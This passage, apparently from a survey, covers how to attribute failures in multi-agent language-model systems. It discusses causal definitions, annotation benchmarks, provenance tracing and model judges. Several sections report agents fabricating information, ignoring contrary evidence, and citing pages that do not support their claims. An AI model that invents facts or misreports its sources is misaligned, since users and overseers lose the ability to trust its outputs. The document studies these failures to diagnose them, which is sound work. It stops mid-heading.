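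Wang and colleagues checked all 11 runs with a later origin by hand. In most of them, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. Correcting the repaired mistake would not have rescued the run, so those labels seem to violate the benchmark's own definition.

Annotators can test a label by correcting the step they marked as the cause. For *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, they wrote a replacement for that step and resumed the agent from there. A successful rerun supports the claim that the step lies on a causal path to the failure but, as the paper points out, does not show that it is the only cause.

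### Joint causes and overdetermination

The rescue rule is a version of the "but for" test, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. In the Northfield run, the planner's mistake and the checker's mistake are joint causes under this test, because the failure required both. The rules therefore differ in whether they name the earliest or the latest of the necessary causes.

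The searcher also passes the test, because the answer would have been right if the searcher had ignored the plan and collected the figures to June. The test cannot distinguish a step that introduced an error from one that passed it on, so an investigator needs the contracts to tell them apart.

The but-for test fails altogether when either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose there is no checker, the planner gets the year wrong, and the searcher independently opens the accounts of Northfield Foods, a different company. Correcting only one mistake still leaves an answer about the wrong year or the wrong company, so neither mistake counts as a cause under the but-for test, and the rescue rule can't be used to choose between them. The origin rule works better here. It selects the planner, and Wang and colleagues' protocol also lets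 annotators record a second, independent fault. They recorded one in 34 of 95 failed runs, although they did not test whether either fault alone would have been enough to cause the failure.

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted faults in the messages that programs relied on in a simulated payment system. In 126 episodes, two faults caused a loss only in combination, and in another 70, either fault alone was enough. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in all of the episodes that required both faults, but in none of those where either was enough. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose combined repair removed the loss found the cause in every episode.

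These results come from deterministic programs rather than language models, so one rerun per repair was enough. No set had to contain more than two messages, but an episode with 12 candidate faults, the most that occurred, still has 12 single repairs and 66 pairs. With a language model, each would need many reruns.

Sharma also tried a method that could change only the agent's actions. It attributed the failure to the agent in every episode where the messages were at fault, because it could not represent any other cause. *ReCast* also considers only model actions as possible causes.

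### Degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that can handle overdetermination. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the modified form of this account to teams of agents. Under this definition, a set of events is a cause of an outcome if changing those events, while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller part of the set meets that condition. In the example with the wrong year and the wrong company, the two mistakes together are the cause.

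Holding facts fixed matters when one component would have done what another did. Suppose two support agents both decide to pay a refund that the rules forbid. Agent A pays it, and agent B sees the payment and stops. Under the but-for test, A is not a cause, because B would have paid if A had not. On Halpern and Pearl's account, we may hold fixed the fact that B did not pay. There would then be no refund without A's action, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because its decision never took effect.

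Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event.

| Case | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Wrong date and failed check, both needed | 1 for each |
| Wrong year and wrong company, either enough | 1/2 for each |
| Agent A pays the refund, agent B stops | 1/2 for A, 0 for B |
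| Five agents vote 3 to 2 for a wrong answer | 1 for each of the three |
| Five agents vote 5 to 0 for a wrong answer | 1/3 for each |

In the unanimous vote, two other agents must change their votes before the result depends on a third, so *k* is 2. The degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. (Shapley values, a method from game theory, do divide a total into shares.)

The degrees share one weakness with the but-for test. The searcher in the original Northfield run also gets a 1 for following its plan. To deal with this, Du and Chen label components as conduits if they faithfully pass on earlier content. They also ask separately whether a component had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach made a difference. Separating these questions is clearer than building the checker's duty into the definition of the causal step, as TraceElephant does. For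 example, Agent B may have breached its duty by deciding to pay, even though the breach changed nothing.

To find causes in this sense, an investigator needs a model of how every component would have responded to each change. Du and Chen note that the task is computationally hard in general. For systems that do not replay exactly, they instead use repeated reruns and statistical evidence.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* divides the effect of a single action into the part that passes through later agents' decisions and the part that passes through the environment. An engineer could use this to see how much of the damage from a bad plan depended on the agents that came after the planner.

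### How much experts disagree

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs in Who&When, and each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. The published benchmark has one label per run, so missing a contested label lowers a tool's score as much as missing an obvious one.

Chen and colleagues measured how much experts agreed before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts agreed more about which agent was responsible for a failure (0.72) than about which step was (0.64).

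*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026), which introduced the benchmark MP-Bench, argues against labeling a single step as the cause of a failure. Three experienced annotators read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. The researchers deliberately gave them no guiding perspective. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between annotators reached about 60%.

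The 60% figure appears to leave out the steps that nobody marked, because the other three figures imply that two annotators disagreed on an average of 56% of the marked steps. Counting every step in the runs, the annotators must have agreed much more often.

In and colleagues argue that experts disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of how a correct run should have gone. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. They conclude that several attributions can be valid at once, and that earlier benchmarks made automatic judges look worse than they are by accepting only one.

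### Can a fixed rule restore a single answer?

One reply is that the annotators were free to answer different questions. In the Northfield run, one might mark the planner as the origin of the error and another might mark the checker as the last step that could have caught it, even if they agreed on what happened. A shared rule would remove that kind of disagreement.

Several studies that gave annotators a shared rule did find high agreement. Qi and colleagues call the task inherently ambiguous, but they told their annotators to choose the earliest responsible mistake, and agreement on a customer-service benchmark reached a kappa of 0.91. (Kappa, like alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance.) The kappa for *TrajAudit* was 0.78. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, annotators traced each failure back to its earliest causal mistake and chose exactly the same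 step 85.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both of their annotators worked from the same draft by a language model, which may have raised their agreement.

Annotators can disagree about which step caused a failure even when they share a rule for choosing it. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that was never repaired, but pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The benchmark's runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, so annotators may have missed things. They may also have disagreed about which early steps were mistakes, which the rule does not settle.

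Researchers would also have to agree on which step counts as the cause when a checker misses an earlier error. In *LongRCA Bench*, the cause is still the step that introduced the error, while under TraceElephant's provision it is the checker. The Northfield run would therefore count against the planner in *LongRCA Bench* and against the checker in TraceElephant, and a tool that gave the right answer for one benchmark would lose credit on the other.

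Researchers can also create a single right answer by injecting an error themselves. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 12,326 labels from runs in which its developers replayed the opening steps exactly and then injected one error. The injected step is the right answer because the developers put the error there. This is a good way to test a tool, but it cannot show that natural failures have only one cause.

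A failed run therefore does not come with a single correct label, as In and colleagues argue. They go too far if they mean that no rule could supply one. A rule such as "earliest unrepaired mistake" gives one answer for most runs, provided that people agree on what each component should have done. The analysts who disagree about searching the web first need a clearer contract for what each component should do, because a stricter definition of "cause" will not settle that. Researchers could test whether a fixed rule produces a single label by having the same annotators label the same runs with and without it.

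Some benchmarks partly relax the rule that each failure gets a single label. *SearchAuditor* (2026) marks one critical step along with a span of nearby steps. MP-Bench ranks steps by how many annotators marked them, and In and colleagues suggest repairing the top ones first. But a ranking doesn't show why two steps are on the list, and the repair depends on the reason. If the failure required both mistakes, repairing one is enough to prevent it. If either mistake alone could have caused the failure, the engineer has to repair both. If the annotators disagreed about whether one of the steps was a mistake at all, someone has to decide what that step was supposed to do before repairing anything.

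## How often each origin appears in recorded failures

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed count of where failures begin. In each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure.

Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When. Twenty-nine of those were runs of Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 59 used teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question. The remaining seven runs came from traces published with the MAST taxonomy. Wang and colleagues dropped seven very long traces and annotated batches until their budget ran out, so the sample was not random, although the Who&When runs they finished match those in the whole benchmark in length.

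A separate instance of Claude read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields, following a four-page protocol that Wang and colleagues had revised after a pilot on 20 traces. Each step it named had to correspond to a place in the trace, so a reader can check it. A figure on human agreement is missing. The closest substitute is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, in which the origin fell within one step of the labelled step in 52 of 88 runs. That comparison doesn't measure whether Claude chose the right kind of fault.

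### What the 95 runs contained

| Earliest fault | Runs | Share | Kind of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 40 | 42% | Introduced |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% | Introduced |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% | Introduced |
| Coordination | 8 | 8% | Depends on the case |
| Interface | 7 | 7% | Inherited, if the tool is outside the boundary |
| Specification | 4 | 4% | Inherited |
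| Environment | 1 | 1% | Inherited |

The right-hand column, which is not part of Wang and colleagues' scheme, shows 75 introduced errors (79%), 12 inherited errors (13%) and 8 coordination faults (8%). If the tools are counted as part of the system, the 7 interface faults move from inherited to introduced, which makes 82 introduced errors and 5 inherited.

Propagation was common, although a table of origins doesn't include it. In 74 of the runs, an agent kept a wrong statement or plan and used it again.

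The eight coordination faults are not a count of interaction errors. In ten runs, CaptainAgent's manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. These are introduced errors, because the manager broke its contract. Only eight runs are labeled "coordination", so at least two of the ten must have a different label. Those may be among the four "specification" faults, since the team received a defective brief. If so, the table slightly overstates the number of inherited errors.

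The protocol could not have counted interaction errors, because it requires annotators to identify the earliest fault, and in a true interaction error no component is at fault. In the example where the analyst subtracted dollars from euros, an annotator would have had to blame a step that met its contract.

The table also leaves out second faults. Wang and colleagues report 34 runs with a second, independent fault in one place and 26 in another. The figures are consistent because the 26 excludes 8 runs in which the second fault was a crash that the harness handled badly.

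### Early origins and unused evidence

In the Who&When runs, the origin lay a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. Misread observations took longer to surface (8.5 steps) than wrong decisions (6) or fabrications (5). The early position is partly due to the protocol's focus on the earliest fault. The 18% figure can also seem more dramatic than it is, because a typical CaptainAgent run in the sample had nine steps, and 18% of nine steps is less than two.

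In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error. In 60 of those (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent acted on it.

The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures do not show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. When an agent notices the evidence and corrects the mistake, the run is more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. The same selection affects the finding that no agent's response fully removed the wrong belief or plan, because a response that did remove it might have saved the run.

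Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 70 of the 95 runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so a restored run would have repeated it. These are judgements about traces, since nobody reran the systems with the controls in place.

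### Answers that no agent gave

Magentic-One's orchestrator regularly asks its model to update a ledger of the team's progress. The content-filter crashes in Who&When occurred when the provider's filter rejected one of these requests. The experiment's script then printed its own "final answer".

Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the text of all the logs, so the result does not depend on Claude's annotations. All 26 were among the 58 hand-crafted runs, with none among the 126 CaptainAgent runs. When the benchmark attributes one of the 25 invented answers to an agent other than the orchestrator, that agent is usually the web surfer.

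The labels may be right. If the web surfer had found the right page early, the orchestrator might have finished before the filter stopped it. But if the filter would have stopped the run anyway, the run would have failed even with the web surfer corrected, and the label breaks the benchmark's own rule. Only a rerun could show which is true. Until then, 25 labels (43% of the hand-crafted runs and 14% of the whole benchmark) depend on an untested assumption.

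A tool scored on the benchmark would get no credit for correctly reporting that the harness had made up the answer, while one that routinely attributed failures to the web surfer would score well. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and that evaluators report them separately.

Their table of origins does not show the crashes either. About 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs they annotated ended with an answer from the script, yet none of the 95 origins has the phase and location they assign to this fault. A crash at the end of a run is not the origin if an earlier fault also contributed.

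### Why symptom labels do not identify origins

Many published failure counts describe symptoms. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops the best-known taxonomy, MAST, from runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Examples of modes | Latest published share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
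| Inter-agent misalignment | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning | 32.4% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly | 23.5% |

The shares add up to about 100% even though a run can show several modes, so they must be shares of all the labels, not of failed runs. A language model labelled the 1,642 runs used to calculate them. Three human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 runs.

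The category names do not always identify where an error originated. "System design" includes cases where an agent disobeyed a clear specification, which is an error the agent introduced. "Inter-agent misalignment" includes cases where an agent's actions contradict its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent.

Wang and colleagues also assigned MAST modes to their 95 runs to see how symptoms relate to origins. They found "incorrect verification" in 44 runs, which had five kinds of origin: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 coordination faults, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. The origin was an introduced error in 36 of the 44 runs, or 82%, compared with 79% of all the runs. An engineer who knows that a verifier approved something wrong can therefore infer almost nothing from that about whether the error was introduced or inherited.

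An error's origin determines what the verifier should have checked. The verifier had to request the source to catch a fabricated fact, and compare the task with the user's original question to catch a garbled handoff. Trying to improve verification without knowing the origin could mean adding a check for the wrong thing.

Some symptom labels are more informative about where the error began. Of the 15 runs labelled "task derailment", 9 began with the faulty handoff from CaptainAgent's manager. This link is probably due in large part to CaptainAgent itself, since all 10 faults of this type occurred in its teams.

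### A comparison with AgentRx

Human annotators produced a separate set of counts for AgentRx, a benchmark and diagnostic tool from Microsoft. It had 115 annotated failures when Microsoft announced it in *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, and the current version, described in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), has 170. For each run, annotators marked the earliest failure from which the system did not recover and gave it one of nine categories. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.89.

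The runs come from four groups. In τ-bench, one agent serves simulated retail customers. In Flash, a team of agents diagnoses incidents in production cloud services. The Magentic-One runs are from Who&When, and the mixed group combines runs from MAST and Who&When.

| Category | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Mixed (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions or the plan | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
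| Invented information | 3% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Misread an output | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Lacked information from the user or task | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Met a safety filter or access block | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Lost a connection | 3% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

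The top five categories mostly describe introduced errors. Together they account for 59% of the τ-bench failures, 67% for Flash, 70% for Magentic-One and 93% for the mixed group, though Barke and colleagues do not add them up this way. Across all 170 runs the share is 73%, close to the 79% that Wang and colleagues counted.

The true share may be higher, because AgentRx's category for missing information includes agents that could have asked for a detail and didn't. Wang and colleagues' rule puts an agent at fault if it could have noticed the gap. Like their protocol, AgentRx cannot count interaction errors, since it puts failed handoffs in the same category as misread outputs and also requires a step that failed.

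AgentRx has a category for the content-filter crashes, but its annotators put only 9 of their 44 Magentic-One runs in it, and the category also covers websites that block automated visitors. If crashes were as common in those 44 runs as in the full set, about 20 runs contained one. In one run, the filter intervened at step 51 and an unsupported answer followed. The annotators traced the failure to the orchestrator's earlier, mistaken assumption that a PDF had been downloaded, and treated the crash as a symptom. That is reasonable under their definition, but it again leaves the harness's invented answer out of the count.

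### Which shares would transfer to other systems

The finding that most errors are introduced is the one most likely to hold elsewhere, because it appears in all four AgentRx groups and under two different protocols. The exact figure will not transfer. Most of these runs attempt prepared benchmark questions with known answers, which leaves little room for defective briefs. None of the 95 runs annotated by Wang and colleagues involved a human participant, and in 92 of them no action affected a shared or outside system. Annotators working from a trace also tend to miss false information that an agent copied accurately from a document. In a firm whose agents read old filings and vague emails, inherited errors are probably more common than these counts suggest.

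The share of fabrications depends heavily on the system. Wang and colleagues found 7% for Magentic-One and 39% for CaptainAgent, so their overall 26% mainly reflects how many runs of each they annotated. Barke and colleagues found a similar 9% for Magentic-One. Zhang and colleagues report that CaptainAgent's teams ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may fabricate more or less often in the same role.

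The share of failures from each origin can differ greatly between tasks, even for one system using one model. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, analyzes failures in AgentVerse, which assembles a team of agents for each problem. When AgentVerse ran on a model with 14 billion parameters, answers in the wrong format caused about 22% of its failures on one set of science questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

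The share of failures in each MAST category depends on how a system is built. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that some MAST failure modes, such as losing the conversation history or resetting the conversation, assume that agents run in one shared process. They found no counterpart to these modes when each agent kept its own context.

The 45% crash rate comes from one experimental set-up and should not be expected in others. The text search for provider errors that uncovered it is still worth copying, because it takes very little effort and doesn't require judging what was to blame.

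An error's share of failures can also change when its frequency doesn't. If a better model removed all 25 fabrications from Wang and colleagues' runs and those runs then succeeded, misread observations would rise from 11% of failures to 14%, even though their number stayed the same. To know whether a change helped, a team has to count each kind of error per hundred runs, including successful runs.

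## Reading the record: provenance tracing and model judges

Most recorded failures begin with an introduced error, but an engineer still has to find out what happened in a particular run. Reading that run's trace takes the least effort. Provenance tracing follows each figure or statement from the component that produced it to the components that used it. Alternatively, the engineer can give the trace to a language model, often called a judge, and ask which step went wrong. Neither method reruns the system, so both depend entirely on what the trace contains.

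### What the log must contain

A log of outputs looks the same whether the revenue extractor misread the filing or copied from an outdated one, so finding the error requires a fuller record.

| What to record | In the margin example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's complete input | The extractor's prompt, with the text of the filing | Whether the extractor misread 400 or copied 440 |
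| Each step's complete output | "Revenue: 440" | What the analyst had to work with |
| The source and version of each document | The filing's address, date and contents | Whether a newer filing has replaced it |
| The version of each component | The model, its instructions and the harness code | Whether the error began after a recent change |
| Every write to memory | A saved note, "revenue 440", with its run and source | Whether today's figure is last week's mistake |

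Developers can often capture the inputs without modifying the agents. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the model provider to copy every request and response. A request includes the role's instructions, the messages visible to the model at that moment and anything the harness added. A list of outputs shows only the order of events, not the input each component received.

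Memory needs particular care because its contents remain after the run ends. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing each memory with its type of source, its time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it and the operation that produced it, such as copying or summarising. A revenue figure of 440 copied from the annual filing deserves more trust than an estimate of about 440 inferred from last year's growth, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell which it is.

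### Following a figure back and forward

A program can turn such a log into a graph of producers and consumers. In the survey's version, some nodes are items with content, such as documents and figures, and others are events, such as a call to a model. A single log entry often combines a tool call with its result, so the program has to split it into an event and an item. It then links each step to the items it received and the items it produced. With arrows for the flow of information, the main path in the margin example is:

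filing → revenue extractor → "440" → analyst → "31.8%" → checker → "approved" → harness → answer

A side branch runs from the filing through the costs extractor to "300", and from there to the analyst.

The investigator traces the wrong answer backward, checking at each step whether the output follows from the input. The harness sent the figure it received, and the checker repeated the arithmetic correctly. The analyst correctly calculated (440 − 300) / 440 as 31.8%. The costs of 300 match the filing, but the revenue of 440 does not, because the filing gives 400. The error therefore came from the revenue extractor, the only step that received a correct input and produced a wrong output.

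If the filing itself is out of date and gives 440, all of these checks pass and the trace leads back to the filing, which came from outside the system. This suggests an inherited error.

The next task is to trace the 440 forward and list everything that used it. The figure may also have gone into a tax estimate, a growth forecast and a saved note, which would still need correcting after someone fixes the margin. Tracing forward also shows whether the mistake reached the wrong answer at all, since a later step may have corrected it.

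### Which links a log can prove

These walks treat everything in a component's input as a possible influence, though some of it may have had no effect. Suppose the analyst receives the extractor's revenue figure of 440 along with a news article that gives the same figure. The graph links both to the analyst. If the analyst took the number from the article, a correct extractor would not have changed the answer, but we can't tell from the log which source the analyst used.

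The survey by Wang and colleagues separates "use", which means only that the harness supplied an item to a step, from "depend on", which means that the step would have behaved differently without the item. In one of its examples, a step uses a document but does not depend on it, because replaying the step without the document produces a tool call with exactly the same arguments. A log is enough to establish use, but establishing dependence requires either an intervention, such as removing the item and rerunning the step, or specialized tracking of how information flows through the system.

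Two more of the survey's nine relations help separate kinds of error. An item "derives" from another if its content is a transformation of the other's content, and it "supports" another if it gives good reason to believe the other. The misread 440 derives from the filing, but the filing doesn't support it. A 440 copied from an outdated filing derives from that filing, which also supports it, but a newer filing contradicts it. The analyst's 31.8% derives from the 440, which also supports it, as expected for a propagated error.

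No log contains these relations either, so a person or a model has to read both texts and judge how they are related. The agent's own citations are the weakest evidence, since an agent can cite a page that does not support its claim. A provenance graph therefore mixes recorded facts with opinions, and careful annotators may draw different graphs of the same run. The survey advises teams that want auditable agents to log whole steps and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for judging support, since logging every token would provide neither.

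The survey also found large gaps in what existing systems record. It covers 71 works, including a catalogue of 25 benchmark entries, none of which captures user requests, documents, tool calls, memory, messages between agents, intermediate claims and changes to outside systems together in a single trace. The memory systems it reviews can write and retrieve entries, but none fully supports handling conflicting entries or checking an entry against its evidence. Security tools that track influence from outside do this better, but they recover how the current run used an entry, not the entry's history. An investigator who traces 440 back to a saved note will often find no record of where the note came from.

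None of the observability and provenance systems in the survey is reported to protect its traces against later editing. This hardly matters when engineers debug their own system, but it matters a great deal if a firm and the supplier of its retriever disagree about who caused a loss, because whichever of them holds the log could have changed it. The survey covers a hand-picked set of works and had no independent second coder, so a feature missing from its tables is only modest evidence that nobody has built it.

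### From a claim to its evidence

LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) is a working system that traces claims to evidence. It runs alongside an unmodified coding agent, in this case OpenAI's Codex. It copies the session transcript, and ordinary code divides the transcript into records of messages, tool calls and results. If a line is unfamiliar, the code marks the gap instead of silently dropping the line.

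A separate language model, the tracer, then interprets the records. It groups them into units of work, such as a command and its result, groups those units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating, and draws labelled links between them. A reviewer who doubts a claim can follow a "supports" link to a table or plot, a "produces" link to the command that made it, and a "checked by" link to any test of it. The reviewer can open the original records at each point.

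In one demonstration, an agent running on GPT-5.5 analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script crashed because an optional piece of software was missing. A reviewer could trace the agent's final claim about daily pollution patterns back to the plot and tables, and from there to the crash, the repair and the successful rerun. In another demonstration, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and its closing message reported one passing test run. The provenance graph showed that the original tests covered the function's main behaviour, while a later test covered a safeguard the agent had added afterwards.

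These are demonstrations. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the tracer's links are right or whether a second pass over the same session would produce the same graph. In the margin example, the tracer might well draw a "supports" link from the filing to the 440, because the extractor had just read the filing. The reviewer would still have to open the filing to find the 400. Kim and colleagues describe the graph as an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth.

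### From a sentence to its source

Links between steps are harder to trace when a component rewrites what it receives, because a text search may no longer find them. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared wording survived in 71 sentences from a model's answers to Chinese questions about web pages. Similarity was about 0.05 on a score based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Plagiarism checkers look for roughly 0.51.

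LMLineage compares meanings instead, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words or passages with similar meanings close together. For each sentence in the output, it does the following:

1. Within each input document, it looks for the stretch of text that best matches the sentence word by word, with a bonus for longer stretches.
2. It computes the similarity *s* between the whole sentence and the best stretch from each document.
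3. It attributes the sentence to the document with the highest *s*.
4. It passes on the origin already recorded for that stretch, with its confidence multiplied by *s*, and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

In a real session, this process attributed one sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. It uses only the recorded text, without access to the model's internals or further calls to the model.

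Hou and colleagues tested the system on answers from three models, with 63 to 70 sentences each. It correctly identified the source as the user's prompt, the web page or the model's own knowledge for 66% to 79% of the sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every sentence on the web page was much slower and only 41% to 57% accurate, since a page with thousands of sentences will usually contain a close match by chance. When the researchers joined the cases into longer sessions, the system's accuracy was 55% to 63%. They used a language model to help with the reference labels and plan an independent check.

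The most damaging confusion was between the web page and the user's question, which naturally share a topic. In 10 artificial sessions that changed subject halfway, the system was supposed to detect when the first web page was no longer being used. It failed in 7 because it had attributed the earlier answers to the question and never registered the page as a source. In error tracing, the same confusion would make it hard to tell whether an error came from a faulty brief or a faulty document.

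Similarity of meaning is also a poor test for a misread number. "Revenue was 440 million" and "revenue was 400 million" are nearly the same sentence, so a method of this kind would probably trace the 440 to the filing with high confidence. The figure did derive from the filing, but a reader could easily conclude that the filing supports it. A loose but accurate paraphrase can look like a fabrication, because its similarity score is low and much of it is therefore counted as the model's own knowledge.

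### Errors that leave no trace in the graph

Suppose the filing's main table gives revenue as 440 and a footnote corrects it to 400. The extractor reads both and reports 440. The graph can link the wrong answer back to the table but not to the footnote, because the footnote didn't contribute to any output.

The survey by Wang and colleagues offers a way to search for omissions. An item counts as omitted if it was available to the run but supports no claim in the answer. The footnote would meet this definition, but so would nearly every other line of the filing, because a profit margin needs only two figures. Picking out the omission that mattered requires knowing what the extractor should have reported. If the correction appears only in a document that the retriever never fetched, the graph has no node for it.

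The backward walk also fails on interaction errors. When the extractors report revenue in euros and costs in dollars, the investigator finds that the revenue of 400 and the costs of 330 both match the filing and that the arithmetic is right, so the walk ends without finding a faulty node. To find the error, the investigator has to compare what entered and left each handoff, and notice that the filing has "330 million dollars" where the analyst's prompt has "330". That comparison fails too when two agents each spend six units from a shared budget of ten, because no information passed between them and the graph has no path on which the conflict could appear.

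A judge has the same problem if its instructions demand one agent and one step.

### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures for judging the runs in Who&When:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the question and the complete log, and names the responsible agent and step.
- **Step by step.** The judge receives the log one step at a time and decides whether the latest step contains a mistake. The procedure stops at the first one it finds.
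- **Binary search.** The judge receives the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. The procedure repeats with that half until one step remains.

A judge that reads the whole log at once has the full context, but it has to find one step in a long text. A step-by-step judge stops at its first false alarm, or at a genuine mistake that a later agent repaired. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it will reach an error at step 20 without a false alarm only 38% of the time (0.95<sup>19</sup>). Binary search needs just seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but it cannot recover from a wrong one. If each decision is 90% accurate, all seven are right 48% of the time.

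The 2025 results used GPT-4o as the judge and are now mostly of historical interest. The table averages the scores for the algorithm-generated and hand-crafted runs, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

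Zhang and colleagues' best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, but no single procedure achieved both. The best step score was less than three percentage points above chance. On the hand-crafted runs, the step-by-step procedure used about five times as many tokens as reading the whole record at once.

Some of the failures were near misses. On the hand-crafted runs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step procedure. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may be better off with the all-at-once judge, which is also cheaper to run.

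### What full traces add

The judges in that study had only the agents' outputs. With TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing material matters. Their best method for reading a finished run let a model browse the trace and look up individual inputs, outputs and settings as needed. Given the full trace and the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

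| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No description of the system or its settings | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Most of the drop in step accuracy came from removing the inputs. The agent is easier to guess than the step from outputs alone, because each agent has a recognisable job.

On these traces, the judge found the right step more often when it read everything at once than when it went step by step (28.1% against 16.7%), the opposite of the 2025 study's result. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overloaded the step-by-step judge, whose input grows with every step.

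Early errors remain hard to find. When Chen and colleagues divided the labelled steps in the Magentic-One runs into three equal groups by time, the judge found 8% of the early ones, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. This matters because most of these failures began early, often in the orchestrator's first plan. A late error tends to come with a visible contradiction or a failed action, while a bad plan can look reasonable until something goes wrong much later.

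### Tracing before judging

EMFA, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, combines the two approaches by having a model build a provenance graph before it judges. It has five stages:

1. **Find the symptom.** A model derives the requirements for a successful answer from the user's question alone. EMFA then looks through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question, and compares it with those requirements.
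2. **Structure the log.** A model divides the run into subtasks and links each step to the later steps that used its information. Simple rules add obvious links that the model missed, such as an instruction followed directly by a reply.
3. **Model the spread.** EMFA walks backward from the symptom to collect the steps that fed into it. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, travelled, changed or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
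4. **Choose suspects.** EMFA takes at most two candidate steps from the spreading errors and two from the loops.
5. **Compare the suspects.** A model considers whether a minimal correction of each candidate would have prevented the failure, and names one.

For the margin run, the backward walk would collect the checker, the analyst and both extractors. If the log includes the filing, the forward pass should then mark the revenue extractor as the entry point and the analyst as a carrier.

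In the last stage, which the paper calls "counterfactual verification", the model predicts what would have happened without rerunning anything. This is easy for the margin, because anyone can put 400 into the formula. It is much harder to predict whether a team would have succeeded if its web surfer had opened a different page, since that depends on what the page contained and how four other agents would have reacted to it. Liao and colleagues point out that the annotators of Who&When also relied on judgement instead of reruns. The method is therefore consistent with the benchmark, but a high score only shows agreement with expert opinion and doesn't prove that the correction would have worked.

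With GPT-4o and without the correct answers, EMFA found the right agent in 74.1% of the hand-crafted runs and 66.7% of the algorithm-generated ones. It found the right step in 32.8% and 50.0%, respectively. Weighted by the number of runs, the averages are 69% for the agent and 45% for the step.

The tracing stages account for much of this. When a model chose the suspects directly from the run, with the last stage unchanged, step accuracy was only 19.0% and 29.4%. Leaving out the search for loops barely changed the score on the hand-crafted runs but lowered it from 50.0% to 33.3% on the algorithm-generated runs.

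### How far to trust the scores
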